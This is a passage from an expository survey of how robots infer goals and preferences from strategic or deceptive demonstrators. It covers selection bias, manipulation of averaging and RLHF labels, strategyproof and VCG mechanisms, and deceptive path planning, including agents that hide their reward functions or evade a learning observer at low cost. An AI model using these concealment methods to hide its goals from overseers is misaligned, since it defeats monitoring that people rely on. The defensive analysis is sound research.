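Suppose ten people are recorded crossing the courtyard, and the caretaker, who wants the robot to stay off the lawn, shows it three of the recordings. All three people kept to the pavement. They are literal demonstrators, who always take the pavement if the grass is forbidden and half the time if it is allowed.

If the three walks were a random sample, the chance of all three being on the pavement would be 1 if grass is forbidden and 1/8 if it is allowed, so the evidence would favour "forbidden" by 8 to 1. But the caretaker would have shown three pavement walks whenever he had three to show. He always has three if grass is forbidden, and he has them 94.5% of the time if it is allowed, because there is only a 5.5% chance that fewer than three of the ten people would take the pavement. The evidence therefore favours "forbidden" by only 1/0.945, or 1.06 to 1. A robot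 that started at even odds should now assign a 51% probability to grass being forbidden, rather than the 89% it would assign if it overlooked the caretaker's selection.

To correct for this, the robot calculates the probability that the caretaker would show these walks, instead of the probability that people would take them. The result depends heavily on how many recordings the caretaker could choose from.

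| Walks recorded | Chance of at least three on the pavement if grass is allowed | Evidence for "forbidden" from three pavement walks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 8 to 1 |
| 4 | 31% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2 to 1 |
| 10 | 94.5% | 1.06 to 1 |

If the robot doesn't know the number of recordings, it should average the chances in the middle column. For example, if 3 and 10 recordings are equally likely, the average is 53.5%, and the evidence favours "forbidden" by 1.9 to 1. The robot can also ask for more examples. If the caretaker has to show eight of the ten walks and all eight are on the pavement, the evidence favours "forbidden" by 18 to 1.

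Selected examples can still be informative if they would be hard to find under the other rule. Suppose walkers are careless and cross forbidden grass 12% of the time. A resident who wants the lawn open shows the robot three people crossing it. If these three were a random sample, they would favour "allowed" by 74 to 1. After correcting for the resident's selection, the evidence still favours "allowed" by almost 9 to 1, because at least three out of ten walkers would cross forbidden grass only 11% of the time.

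Selection can also happen before anyone records anything. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that when a company hires people to give feedback on an AI system, its contracting process affects whose preferences the system learns.

### When a sceptical robot can force full disclosure

So far the caretaker has had to show a fixed number of walks. If he can show as many as he likes, the same three recordings favour "allowed" instead of "forbidden". Suppose the robot knows that there are ten recordings. If all ten people had kept to the pavement, the caretaker would have shown all ten recordings, because together they would favour "forbidden" by 1,024 to 1. He showed only three, so somebody must have crossed the grass, and careful people do that only if it is allowed.

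With careless walkers, one crossing isn't conclusive, but the caretaker still gains nothing by hiding it. Suppose nine people took the pavement and one crossed the grass. The ten walks favour "forbidden" by 39 to 1. If the caretaker shows only the nine pavement walks, a robot that assumes the tenth person crossed the grass reaches the same figure. If the tenth person had taken the pavement too, the full set would favour "forbidden" by 288 to 1, and hiding that walk would reduce the figure to 39 to 1.

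Economists call this *unravelling*. Whoever has the most favourable evidence discloses it all, so anyone who holds something back looks worse. The people with the next most favourable evidence then have a reason to disclose everything, and so on. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) traces the result to Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981).

For this to work in the courtyard, the robot needs to know which way the caretaker is biased and how many recordings he has. The caretaker must also be free to show them all and unable to fake any. If the robot doesn't know the number, the caretaker can claim that only three people crossed that day and that he has shown every recording. If the camera failed seven times, a robot that assumes the worst will wrongly treat the missing recordings as ones he chose to hide. An automatic count of crossings and successful recordings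 that the caretaker can't edit would solve both problems.

### What the most extreme example can reveal

The robot or its engineers often have time for only a few examples, and a fixed limit on their number prevents unravelling. Di Tillio and colleagues study this case. Someone privately sees $k$ measurements, each the sum of an unknown quantity and random noise, and shows an evaluator the $n$ highest. These selected measurements can be more informative than $n$ random ones.

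Suppose the robot has to learn how far to stay from the flowerbed. People's distances vary with a standard deviation of 20 cm, and a gardener shows the robot whichever of ten people stayed furthest away. If the variation follows a bell curve, that person is on average 31 cm further away than is typical, so a robot that doesn't know about the selection will stay about 31 cm too far from the flowers. If it does know, it can subtract 31 cm and get a better estimate than it would from a random person, because the furthest distance has a standard deviation of only 12 cm from one group of ten to another.

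The advantage disappears if the variation is exponential, meaning that nobody goes closer than a certain limit, most people stay just outside it, and a few keep well away. The table gives the standard deviation of the robot's estimate after it corrects for the selection. The figures come from an additional calculation.

| Variation between people | Random person | Furthest of ten | Closest of ten |
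|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 20 cm | 12 cm | 12 cm |
| Exponential | 20 cm | 25 cm | 2 cm |

Very large distances are rare under a bell curve, so the furthest of ten people tends to be at a similar distance each time. An exponential distribution has a longer upper tail, and the furthest person could be almost anywhere in it. But the closest person is almost at the limit, so someone who wants the robot to cut close to the flowerbed would accidentally give it an excellent estimate.

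Di Tillio and colleagues show that when an evaluator sees a single example, choosing the highest from a larger pool always helps the evaluator if $\log(-\log F)$ is concave and always hurts if it is convex, where $F(x)$ is the probability that the noise is below $x$. If the noise is normally distributed, the estimate becomes exact as the pool grows without limit.

The robot learned so little from the caretaker's three walks because each recording showed only whether the person took the pavement. The best of ten walks on a yes-or-no measure is almost always a yes. Recording distances or times instead gives the robot more information.

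The robot also needs to know how the gardener chose the example. If the gardener showed a random person from among those who stayed at least a metre away, bell-curve variation would no longer help. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that a cutoff like this makes the example less informative than an unselected one.

They also show that an evaluator can do better by accepting only one example than by allowing full disclosure. This holds if examples take little effort to collect but a lot to review, and if the upper tail of the noise distribution resembles that of a bell curve. The limit gives whoever submits the example a reason to search through many for the best one, and the evaluator benefits from that search without having to review the rest. In French teaching examinations, candidates similarly draw two subjects and choose the one that best shows their knowledge.

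### Several people who each want the robot to serve them

A demonstrator can influence the robot without hiding anything. Fickinger and colleagues study this in *multi-principal assistance games*, which extend cooperative inverse reinforcement learning to several people with different reward functions. Each person gives a demonstration, and the robot then tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. In a follow-up paper by Fickinger and colleagues, person $i$ chooses the demonstration $\tau_i$ that maximises

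$$\beta\, R_i(\tau_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[R_i(\tau_{\text{robot}})\right]$$

The first term is what she gets from doing the task herself, and the second is what she expects from the robot's later behaviour, $\tau_{\text{robot}}$, which depends on everyone's demonstrations. The weight β is how much the demonstration matters to her compared with what the robot does afterwards. (It has nothing to do with the β that some papers use for how carefully people choose.)

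The two flatmates whose thermostat averages their settings are a simple case. Suppose that the first, who likes 19 degrees, is honest, and that discomfort grows with the square of the distance from the preferred temperature. The second, who likes 23, then does best by setting the dial too high by

$$\frac{4}{1+4\beta}\ \text{degrees}$$

If the temperature during the demonstration doesn't matter to him, β is 0 and he sets 27, as in the earlier example. If it matters as much as the later temperature, he sets 23.8. At a β of 10 he exaggerates by only a tenth of a degree.

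The first flatmate can do the same in the other direction. If neither minds the temperature while demonstrating and the dial runs from 10 to 30 degrees, one ends up choosing 10 and the other 30. The average is then 20, although honest choices would average 21. The result depends on the limits of the dial and has little to do with what either flatmate wants.

Maximum-entropy IRL has the same weakness because it matches the average of the demonstrators' feature totals. With $N$ demonstrators, someone who wants the robot to match her own ideal totals can aim for

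$$N \times (\text{her ideal totals}) - (\text{the sum of everyone else's totals})$$

For the second flatmate, this is 2 × 23 − 19 = 27. In a larger task, there may be no route that produces the totals she needs, so Fickinger and colleagues search for the route that comes closest. They show that a computer can find it in polynomial time, so the difficulty of the calculation offers little protection against misleading demonstrations. In a small grid world, the second person's best demonstration was honest when the first person had similar tastes, but not when their tastes were opposed.

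### Why no general rule guarantees honesty

The designer could replace averaging with another rule, but a theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in 1978 limits what any rule can do. Call a rule *straightforward* if everyone has a best choice that doesn't depend on what the others do. Gibbard proved that every straightforward rule is one of the following, or a random mixture of them:

- a rule under which one person chooses from a fixed menu;
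- a rule that allows only two outcomes.

Fickinger and colleagues apply this to demonstrations that matter only through their effect on the robot. Under any other rule, a demonstrator may have to predict what the others will do and adjust her demonstration accordingly. The theorem covers every possible combination of preferences, so it doesn't mean that people in a particular house will mislead their robot.

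For example, three flatmates vote on which of three cleaning routines a robot should use. One of them values the routines at 0.6, 0.38 and 0.02. Of the other two, one votes for her second choice and one for her third. If she votes honestly, the routines tie, and breaking the tie at random gives her 0.33 on average. If she votes for her second choice, it wins and she gets 0.38.

Now suppose she votes for a routine by cleaning the flat with it herself, and β is 1. Demonstrating her favourite is worth 0.6 + 0.33 = 0.93, and demonstrating her second choice is worth 0.38 + 0.38 = 0.76, so she is honest. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that the share of possible preferences over three routines that are open to this kind of manipulation falls from 1/3 to 1/9.

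### Making the demonstration matter

Fickinger and colleagues call a mechanism *collegial* if people earn enough of their reward through their own work. Let γ be the least that a person can lose by giving a demonstration that isn't one of her best, and $M$ the most she can gain from a change in the robot's behaviour. Misleading the robot costs her at least βγ and gains her at most $M$, so it can never pay if

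$$\beta > \frac{M}{\gamma}$$

If all rewards are whole numbers, γ is at least 1 and any β greater than $M$ is enough. Fickinger and colleagues define γ and $M$ for a single step. In a task with several steps, the argument works only if γ and $M$ are defined for whole trajectories, which can make the required β much larger.

The condition also requires a gap between the best demonstration and the next best. On a continuous dial, the second flatmate can exaggerate slightly with almost no penalty, so he always does, however large β is. If the dial moves only in whole degrees and the first flatmate sets 19, the second is honest once β exceeds 1.75.

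More rounds of demonstration can have the same effect as a larger β. Suppose people work for $T$ rounds, and the robot then acts once, based on each person's most frequent choice. Someone whose favourite option is worth 0.5 and whose next best is worth 0.4 would have to choose something other than her favourite in at least half the rounds to mislead the robot. She would lose at least 0.05 × $T$ by doing this and gain at most 0.5, so it can't leave her better off if there are more than 10 rounds.

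This condition is hard to meet if the robot will replace the people who taught it. If someone demonstrates a job for a week and the robot then does it for five years, β is about 1/260. In one of Fickinger and colleagues' grid worlds, the strategic demonstrator became honest only when β was above 100. The approach seems better suited to a robot that works alongside people and keeps learning from what they do for themselves.

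Fickinger and colleagues' real-world example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from its conversations, and pranksters got it to make racist remarks in less than 24 hours. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages would have had consequences for the sender. Those consequences would probably have deterred many pranksters, though nobody has tested this.

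Honest demonstrations can still leave out what the robot needs to know. Suppose two people value three options at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). Each demonstrates their favourite, and if the robot picks one of those, the total reward is 0.6. The middle option would give 0.8. To find such compromises, Fickinger and colleagues design a system in which the robot carries out a person's choice only the first time they ask for it. People who prefer good things sooner will then ask for the options in order of preference, so the robot learns how each person ranks all the options, but not how strongly they feel about each one.

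### What honest feedback costs

The designer can also look for a *strategyproof* rule, under which nobody gains by misreporting, and accept its limitations. If three flatmates like 19, 21 and 23 degrees, the thermostat can use the median, 21. The flatmate who likes 23 gains nothing by claiming to like 27, because the median would still be 21.

But if they like 19, 19 and 25 degrees, the median is 19, and the sum of their squared distances from it is 36. At the average, 21 degrees, the sum is 24. The median ignores how far the third person's preference is from the others, which removes the incentive to exaggerate it but also makes the median serve the group worse by this measure.

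Most recent work on this problem concerns *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which labelers compare pairs of outputs and a system learns a reward function from their answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes how standard methods in effect combine the answers by a *Borda count*, which scores each option by how many others it beats. A labeler can then help her favourite by marking its closest rival as worse than everything else.

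A single labeler can do a lot of damage, as an example in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows. One labeler disagrees with all the others and claims to care a great deal about a feature that matters to nobody, including him. The exaggerated claim gives him so much influence that the resulting behaviour is worth almost nothing to the group on average, even though excellent behaviour was available.

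They also prove that with $k$ labelers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best possible total reward. For example, suppose each of ten people has a favourite behaviour that is worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and a compromise is worth 0.99 to everybody. If the system picks one person at random and does what they want, nobody has a reason to lie, but the total reward is 1 instead of 9.9.

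To avoid this loss, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and accept a small incentive to misreport. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate each labeler's feature weights from their comparisons, along with a range of plausible values.
2. Take the median of each weight across labelers, and work out how much this median could vary given the ranges.
3. Choose the behaviour that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

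With high probability, a labeler can gain at most

$$C\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons from each labeler, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and $C$ is a constant. The factor κ is larger when the labeler's comparisons say little about some of the behaviours the system could choose. Cutting the possible gain in half takes about four times as many comparisons.

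If everyone is honest, the loss in average reward has a similar bound with two parts. The first part shrinks as the number of labelers grows, because their median gets closer to their average, but this doesn't happen in every population. If two-thirds of people like 19 degrees and the rest like 25, the median stays at 19 and the average at 21 however many you ask. The second part shrinks with more comparisons but grows with the number of labelers, so a larger group also needs more comparisons from each member.

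Kleine Buening and colleagues also have to assume that the system can set the average amount of each feature independently. The courtyard robot can't do this, because it saves time only by crossing grass. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to it, and many other robots have similar trade-offs.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe strategyproof rules in terms of menus. A rule is strategyproof if and only if it is equivalent to offering each person a menu of achievable behaviours that depends only on what the other people report, and then carrying out that person's favourite. A person therefore can't add to their own menu by lying.

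One such rule takes a separate vote on each two-way choice the system will face and counts only which side each person is on, so exaggerating a preference has no effect. Gibbard's result doesn't apply because each vote has only two outcomes and a person's total reward is the sum of her rewards from the separate choices. The rule suits a robot less well if crossing one lawn affects which choices come next.

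Ignoring the strength of preferences can also leave a group worse off. If six people would each gain 1 point from letting the robot cut through a flowerbed and four would each lose 5, a majority vote would allow it and the group would lose 14 points overall.

### Paying for honest answers

Payments can let the system take strong preferences into account without rewarding exaggeration. Suppose an electricity grid operator needs one of two households to turn down its heating. The first would accept no less than 3 dollars to do it, and the second no less than 5. If the operator chooses the household that asks for less and pays what it asks, the first will ask for just under 5. If the operator instead pays the chosen household the amount the other asked for, the first gets 5 dollars for an honest answer and can't raise this by asking for more. The operator gets the household that minds less,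 but pays it 2 dollars more than the least it would accept.

The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism* extends this idea to more complicated decisions by paying people according to how their participation affects everyone else's costs. Few households could state the exact cost of a cold bedroom, so *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) combines the mechanism with learning from comparisons. The system asks each household to choose between pairs of heating plans, estimates its costs from the answers, and then sets the plan and the payments.

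In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons per household, Landolt and colleagues measured how much one household could gain by answering as if its costs were higher than they were. The largest gain was 0.22 when the operator paid the estimated costs and 0.03 under their mechanism. The simulated households followed fixed patterns of misreporting, so the study doesn't show how real people would respond. The researchers also note that the payments may not balance and could leave the operator with a loss.

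Both this mechanism and Kleine Buening and colleagues' median method need plenty of data. Landolt and colleagues' guarantee requires more than $d(d+1)/2$ comparisons per person, which is at least 37 for eight features, and the possible gain from lying then falls only with the square root of the number of comparisons. In their simulation, people could still gain by misreporting when there were few comparisons. These methods therefore offer the least protection when data is scarce, as it is for a household robot that learns from five demonstrations or a dozen questions.

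## Recognising a goal that the demonstrator hides

A demonstrator who hides his goal would rather the robot learned nothing until it is too late to matter, whereas the caretaker and the gardener wanted it to learn something, even if it was wrong. Suppose a security robot watches the courtyard through fixed cameras and can't follow, question or block anyone. When an intruder comes in, the robot has to work out where he is heading early enough to call a guard.

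Older systems compared what they saw with a library of known plans. *Cost-based goal recognition* needs only a map and a list of places he might be going. For each place $g$, the robot works out how far he has gone out of his way if that is his goal:

$$\text{extra}(g) = \text{steps so far} + \text{shortest way on to } g - \text{shortest way from the entrance to } g$$

The less he has gone out of his way for a goal, the more probable it is:

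$$P(g \mid \text{path}) = \frac{P(g)\,e^{-\text{extra}(g)}}{\sum_{g'} P(g')\,e^{-\text{extra}(g')}}$$

Say a path runs four steps from the entrance to a fork, where one branch leads six steps to a storeroom and the other leads four steps to a gate. The intruder wants the storeroom, and the robot starts with even odds. The first four steps suit both goals, so the odds stay even. His fifth step takes him towards the storeroom. The gate is now five steps behind him, so if he wanted the gate, his route would total 10 steps instead of 8. The gate's weight falls to $e^{-2}$, or 0.135, and the probability of the storeroom rises to 1/1.135, or 88%. Another step towards the storeroom raises that probability to 98%.

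The steps he has already taken count equally against every goal, so they cancel out. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) uses this to simplify the calculation. The robot needs to know only where he is now, and it can work out the probabilities for every spot in the courtyard before anyone arrives.

Cost-based recognition is more cautious than the noisy-rational model, in which a literal walker's choice of the pavement was evidence that grass was forbidden. Under cost-based recognition, that choice would not be evidence either way, because the pavement is a shortest route whether or not grass is forbidden. The method counts wasted steps against a goal but does not account for how many other good routes the person could have taken.

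### The last deceptive point

Masters and Sardina call a step truthful if the real goal is then more probable than any other, and deceptive if it isn't. The *last deceptive point* of a route is the last place where some other goal is at least as probable as the real one. The intruder's last deceptive point is the fork, so the six steps he still has to walk are all truthful.

He can't shorten those six steps by taking a cleverer route. Let $a$ be the distance from the entrance to the real goal, $b$ the distance from the entrance to the decoy, and $c$ the distance between the two. The tipping point between them lies at a distance from the real goal of

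$$\frac{c+a-b}{2}$$

which here is (10 + 10 − 8)/2 = 6. Anywhere closer than that, the real goal is the more probable one, however he got there. With several decoys, the smallest of these distances applies.

The robot can calculate this distance for each place it has to protect, even without knowing which goal is real. If the gate were the real goal, the distance would be (10 + 8 − 10)/2 = 4. If a guard needs five steps' time to reach either place, the robot's warning comes early enough for the storeroom but too late for the gate, so the guard should wait nearer the gate.

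These distances assume equal priors. If nine in ten visitors use the gate, the robot still rates the gate as slightly more likely after the intruder's first step towards the storeroom, so the warning drops from six steps to five.

The owner of the courtyard could also change the layout. If the fork came one step after the entrance and both goals stayed as far from the entrance as before, the warning for the storeroom would be nine steps. *Optimizing a Model-Agnostic Measure of Graph Counterdeceptiveness via Reattachment* (2023) applies this idea to road networks. It builds on the last deceptive point to measure how much time an observer has to react, whatever strategy the traveller uses. But Masters and Sardina note that making goals easier to tell apart has a drawback, because an early fork also lets someone start walking convincingly towards the wrong goal sooner.

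### Ambiguity and false trails

A demonstrator who hides a goal can leave the observer undecided or lead it to believe something false. The intruder's first four steps are ambiguous, and they add no distance because they are on his way to the storeroom. To mislead the observer, he could walk to the gate first, where the formula would give a 99.97% probability that the gate is his goal. He would then have to walk back past the fork to the storeroom, taking 18 steps in total instead of 10.

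On the man's way back, the gate remains the most likely goal under the formula until he reaches the fork again. Masters and Sardina point out that a human guard would have stopped believing the gate was the man's goal as soon as he reached it and didn't stay. The formula doesn't account for this because it uses only his current position. A robot should therefore also remember which goals a person has reached and left.

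To measure how much concealment lengthens a route, Masters and Sardina planned routes for 50 problems on maps from video games, each with one real goal and three decoys. The shortest routes to the real goal averaged 215.9 in length. Routes that laid a false trail averaged 375.2, 74% more. The shortest routes that stayed deceptive up to the tipping point averaged 248.7, only 15% more than the shortest routes overall.

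This makes it hard for an observer to detect concealment from the extra distance walked, because people who are chatting or don't know the way often walk 15% further than they need to. A goal can also be hidden without any intent to hide it. A quarter of the way to the tipping point, 68% of the shortest routes still had a decoy at least as probable as the real goal, because several goals lay in the same direction.

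### How suspicious should the observer be?

Masters and Sardina assume the observer doesn't expect deception, which they think is reasonable for a first encounter. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, tested both a naive recognition program and people who had been warned.

Their program extends cost-based recognition from routes to any task where the observer can calculate action values. For each candidate reward function $R$, it adds up how much worse each action was than the best one available:

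$$\Delta_R = \sum_t \left( Q^*_R(s_t,a_t) - \max_{a'} Q^*_R(s_t,a') \right)$$

This is zero if the behaviour is perfect for $R$ and negative otherwise, and $e^{\Delta_R}$ takes the place of $e^{-\text{extra}(g)}$.

Liu and colleagues compared an honest agent with one that behaved ambiguously and two that behaved irrationally on purpose, in route planning and in the game Pac-Man. An observing program, which did not allow for deception, estimated how likely each goal was. Each agent's score was the probability of the most likely wrong goal minus that of the real one, averaged along the route. The honest agent scored −0.24, the ambiguous one −0.16, and the irrational ones −0.13 and −0.009. All four scores are negative, so on average the program gave the real goal a higher probability than the most likely wrong one, though only slightly higher for the most erratic agent. Some of that agent's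 routes were more than four times as long as the honest ones.

They then showed partial routes to 69 people recruited online and told them that the agent might be hiding its destination. After a quarter of the route, participants did hardly better than guessing. After three-quarters, the deceptive agents still misled them, although by then the program had usually identified the goal. The warning also seems to have made participants suspect honest agents. Early in the route, they tended to favour a wrong destination even when the agent was going straight to the right one, presumably because they thought its direction was meant to mislead them. Each participant earned only 4 dollars, and a guard with more at stake might have paid closer attention.

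A robot can account explicitly for deception by estimating what share of walkers deliberately turn the wrong way at the fork. The table assumes that everyone else turns the right way 88% of the time. It comes from an additional calculation and gives the probability that a walker who turns towards the gate wants to go there.

| Share who turn the wrong way on purpose | Probability that the walker wants the gate |
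|---|---|
| 0% | 88% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 33% | 59% |
| 43% | 50% |
| 50% | 44% |

Assuming that a few walkers lay false trails does little harm to the robot's conclusions. If the robot assumes that 43% do, the turn gives it no evidence about where the walker is going. Above 43%, it should treat a turn toward a place as evidence that the walker is going somewhere else. But an intruder who knew this would go straight to the storeroom, because the robot would then conclude that he was probably headed elsewhere.

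The robot can choose a sensible share by considering the extra effort that concealment takes. A false trail to the gate adds eight steps, and someone carrying shopping home has no reason to walk them, while someone who expects the guard to stop him does. The share should therefore depend on what a person would lose if the robot recognised the goal. A single share for everybody who enters the courtyard would be wrong for most of them.

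### Hiding preferences at a small loss

An observer eventually learns a hidden destination by seeing where the person stops, but may never learn a hidden reward function. *Inverse-inverse reinforcement learning* studies how a demonstrator can hide its reward function by deliberately accepting a worse outcome, so that a learner using inverse reinforcement learning has trouble reconstructing it.

In the courtyard, a walker can hide the penalty for walking on grass while giving up few points. Suppose the true penalty is 5 points and a shortcut over the grass would save 6 points' worth of time. An honest walker crosses and comes out 1 point ahead, while a concealing walker gives up that point by going round. A learner that trusts the concealing walker's choice concludes that the penalty is at least 6, which rules out the true value. Choices between nearly equal routes narrow down the penalty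 most closely, and the walker also loses the fewest points by faking them.

The main studies concern a radar that adapts its signal to the target it is tracking. The target can jam the radar more effectively if it can work out what the radar is maximising or what limits it. To do this, the target uses a test from economics called *revealed preference*. The test takes a list of choices and the options available each time, and checks whether any consistent aim could explain all the choices. If so, it produces the whole set of aims that could, which is much like a feasible reward set.

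Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, simulated 100 rounds of this contest. The target knew that the radar was maximising the strength of its signal relative to interference, and tried to infer the radar's power budget. The true budget normally passes the target's test with some margin, and a wide margin lets the target identify it with confidence. The radar deliberately exceeded its budget so that the true value would pass by a smaller margin. They varied the reduction in the margin from 5 to 95%. Exceeding the budget slightly was enough for a large reduction, though larger reductions always required exceeding it by more.

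This is good evidence that hiding can reduce performance only slightly, but the margin measures how well the true budget fits, and the simulation didn't measure whether the target would then jam the radar any less effectively. A fuller study by the same three researchers, *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2022), also covers a target with noisy measurements. There the radar tries to make the target wrongly conclude from a statistical test that no consistent aim explains the radar's behaviour. Again, the radar hid a lot about its aim or its budget with only a small loss of performance.

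In both studies the target doesn't know that the radar is hiding anything. *How can a Cognitive Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2021) had already described the case where the target does know as the natural next one to study, and the later papers leave it open too. An observer who suspects that the radar is hiding something shouldn't discard an explanation just because it barely fits, or even narrowly fails to fit.

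The courtyard robot can be more precise if it can set an upper limit on how much the walker would give up to mislead it. Suppose the limit is 2 points per choice. When the walker refuses a shortcut worth 6 points, the robot concludes only that the penalty is at least 4, which is true. If he had taken it, the robot would have concluded that the penalty is at most 8. Kim and colleagues' bounds for imperfect demonstrators make the same kind of allowance, but here it also covers losses that the demonstrator accepts on purpose. The robot's conclusions are looser, but they remain true despite the deception as long as the limit is high enough.

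It also helps to watch choices where the demonstrator would lose a lot by lying. This walker would lose 45 points by refusing a shortcut worth 50. If he takes it, the robot can infer only that the penalty is below about 50, but he is unlikely to have faked the choice.

### Watching the same demonstrator again

Suppose the robot watches the intruder on ten nights and learns each time where he ended up. If his first turn was misleading every night, and the robot began with no idea how often it would be, the robot should now be 92% sure that his next first turn will also be misleading. When he turns towards the gate, it can be 92% sure that he wants the storeroom. It could be only 88% sure of an honest walker's goal after his first turn, so the intruder's consistent deception makes his goal easier to infer than if he had never hidden it.

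Previous visits also change the prior. If he went to the storeroom on eight of those ten nights, the robot should favour the storeroom before he takes a step, and he can't undo that by walking ambiguously.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, tested how repeated trips affect a traveller's ability to hide its destination. Each run had 400 trips on a grid of 49 by 49 or 100 by 100 squares, with large obstacles and five possible destinations. They repeated the experiment 100 times. The observer was a small neural network already trained on shortest routes with no attempt at deception. On each trip, it saw the first 40 to 60% of the route and gave a probability for each destination. It then used the full route and the true destination to adjust its predictions.

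The observer faced five kinds of agent. One was honest, and two used fixed methods of deception, including Liu and colleagues' ambiguity method. The fourth changed its behaviour after every trip in response to the observer's prediction. The fifth, Cao and colleagues' own, also took account of how the observer was learning.

The ambiguity method worked fairly well at first, because the observer had never seen a deceptive route. But its routes hardly changed, and the observer learned to recognise them. The fourth agent also became less effective, because it was always adapting to an observer that had since improved. By the last trip, the observer recognised every agent's destination early in the route, except the fifth's. The fifth agent took slightly longer routes but kept the observer's probability for the true destination lowest throughout.

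In a second test, pirates chased the agent by heading for whichever destination the observer thought most likely. Cao and colleagues ran 100 trials with the agents and observers as they were after 50, 200 and 400 trips. The pirates caught every kind of agent more often as the observer gained experience, but the capture rate rose much more slowly for the fifth kind. They plot the results as curves without giving exact rates, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

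The observer in this study was also a rather weak learner. It made one small adjustment after each trip, based on that trip alone. An observer that kept all the old routes and retrained on them might have caught up with the fifth agent. It is also unclear whether the true destination changed from trip to trip, as one passage describes, or stayed fixed for a whole run, as another seems to suggest. This matters because if it was fixed, an observer could have learned the usual destination without learning anything about deceptive routes.

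### What the demonstrator knows about the observer

After every trip, Cao and colleagues gave the agents the observer's full list of probabilities, which few real intruders would get. The agents that adapted did so by using this feedback, so an observer can withhold it by keeping its predictions private. The observer should also be careful about reacting visibly, because a guard who runs to the gate reveals the prediction just as clearly.

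The radar likewise has to know which inference method the target uses. Pattanayak and colleagues say that their approach extends to other IRL methods if this condition is met.

Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, show how much an observer's sensors can affect what it infers about a goal. In their example, factories A and B each hold two packages, and a truck has to deliver two of the four. One observer can read from barcodes which factory a package came from, and another can't tell the packages apart. If the truck loads both packages from factory A, the first observer knows which two it is delivering, while the second still has six possible pairs to consider. To plan such a delivery, the truck has to know what each observer can see. If the second observer could also read the barcodes, the plan would fail without the truck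 knowing.

### Deadlines and detours that fit no goal

Concealment often takes time, and the intruder may not have much. Suppose the robot knows that he must reach his destination within 12 steps, before the guard comes round again. The storeroom is 10 steps away, so he can take one step towards the gate and come back. If he takes two, he has walked six steps in all and is eight from the storeroom, and he can no longer get there in time. The robot can cross the storeroom off its list. In general, it can cross off a goal whenever

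$$\text{steps so far} + \text{shortest way on to the goal} > \text{deadline}$$

Given the deadline, the intruder's second step towards the gate proves that he is going there, though he could otherwise have been faking it. The proof holds only if he has no more time than the robot assumes. If he actually has 14 steps, the robot has ruled out his real goal, so it should use the latest deadline it considers plausible.

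In *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner*, Fang, Sadler and Blum (2026) let a deceptive agent plan within a time budget, but the observer it tries to deceive only expects it to take an optimal path. An observer that knew the budget could rule out goals that the paper's observer would still consider possible.

The robot should also check whether a person's route makes sense for any goal. When the intruder first reaches the fork, he has wasted no steps whether he wants the storeroom or the gate, but when he returns to it after walking to the gate, he has wasted eight steps in either case. The formula gives even odds both times because it only compares the goals with one another. The same weakness left the earlier robot confident about the goal of a woman who was only following the shade.

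Liu and colleagues use a measure that would detect the difference. It is how far the behaviour departs from the best way of reaching the goal that fits it best. For the intruder at the fork, this is zero steps the first time and eight the second. They used the measure to generate deceptive behaviour, but it is at least as useful for detecting it. The irrational agents that did best against their recognition program took the longest routes, so this check would expose them most easily. It would be much less effective against someone whose ambiguous route is only 15% longer than the shortest.

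The robot can't tell from a high score why the route was odd. Someone delivering one parcel to the gate and another to the storeroom would walk the same 18 steps as the intruder, and so might a visitor who took a wrong turn. If the robot added "the gate, then the storeroom" to its list of goals, that goal would explain the route perfectly and the robot would predict the next six steps correctly, but it still wouldn't know whether the person was a courier or an intruder.

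## Inferring an opponent's goal while competing with it

So far the security robot could only watch the intruder. Now suppose it also directs a guard, who can stand at the storeroom or at the gate. An intruder who comes back every night will see where the guard stands and adjust, so what the robot infers tonight changes what it observes tomorrow. He also knows that the robot will use anything it learns against him. Inferring his goal is now part of a game, and the robot can't treat his walks as fixed data, because how he walks depends on how he expects the robot to respond.

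### When hiding pays and when it doesn't

In the early 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler began studying games in which only one side knows what is at stake, in reports to the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, according to *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015). *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019) describes two of their smallest examples. The two games below use the same numbers, but the courtyard stories are an addition.

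In the burglary game, the intruder wants something that is either in the storeroom or at the gate, and it is in the same place every night. Each night he goes to one of the two places, and the guard picks one without knowing his choice. The intruder scores 1 if he reaches the place he wants while the guard is at the other, and 0 otherwise. The game is *zero-sum*, which means that the guard loses whatever the intruder gains. The guard finds out afterwards where the intruder went, but not whether he scored. With the intruder's choice as the row, the guard's as the column, and the storeroom first, the scores are

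$$\text{wants the storeroom: }\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{wants the gate: }\begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The guard starts with even odds. If the intruder hides his goal by behaving the same way whichever place he wants, the guard never learns anything, and the two of them are in effect playing the average of the two matrices:

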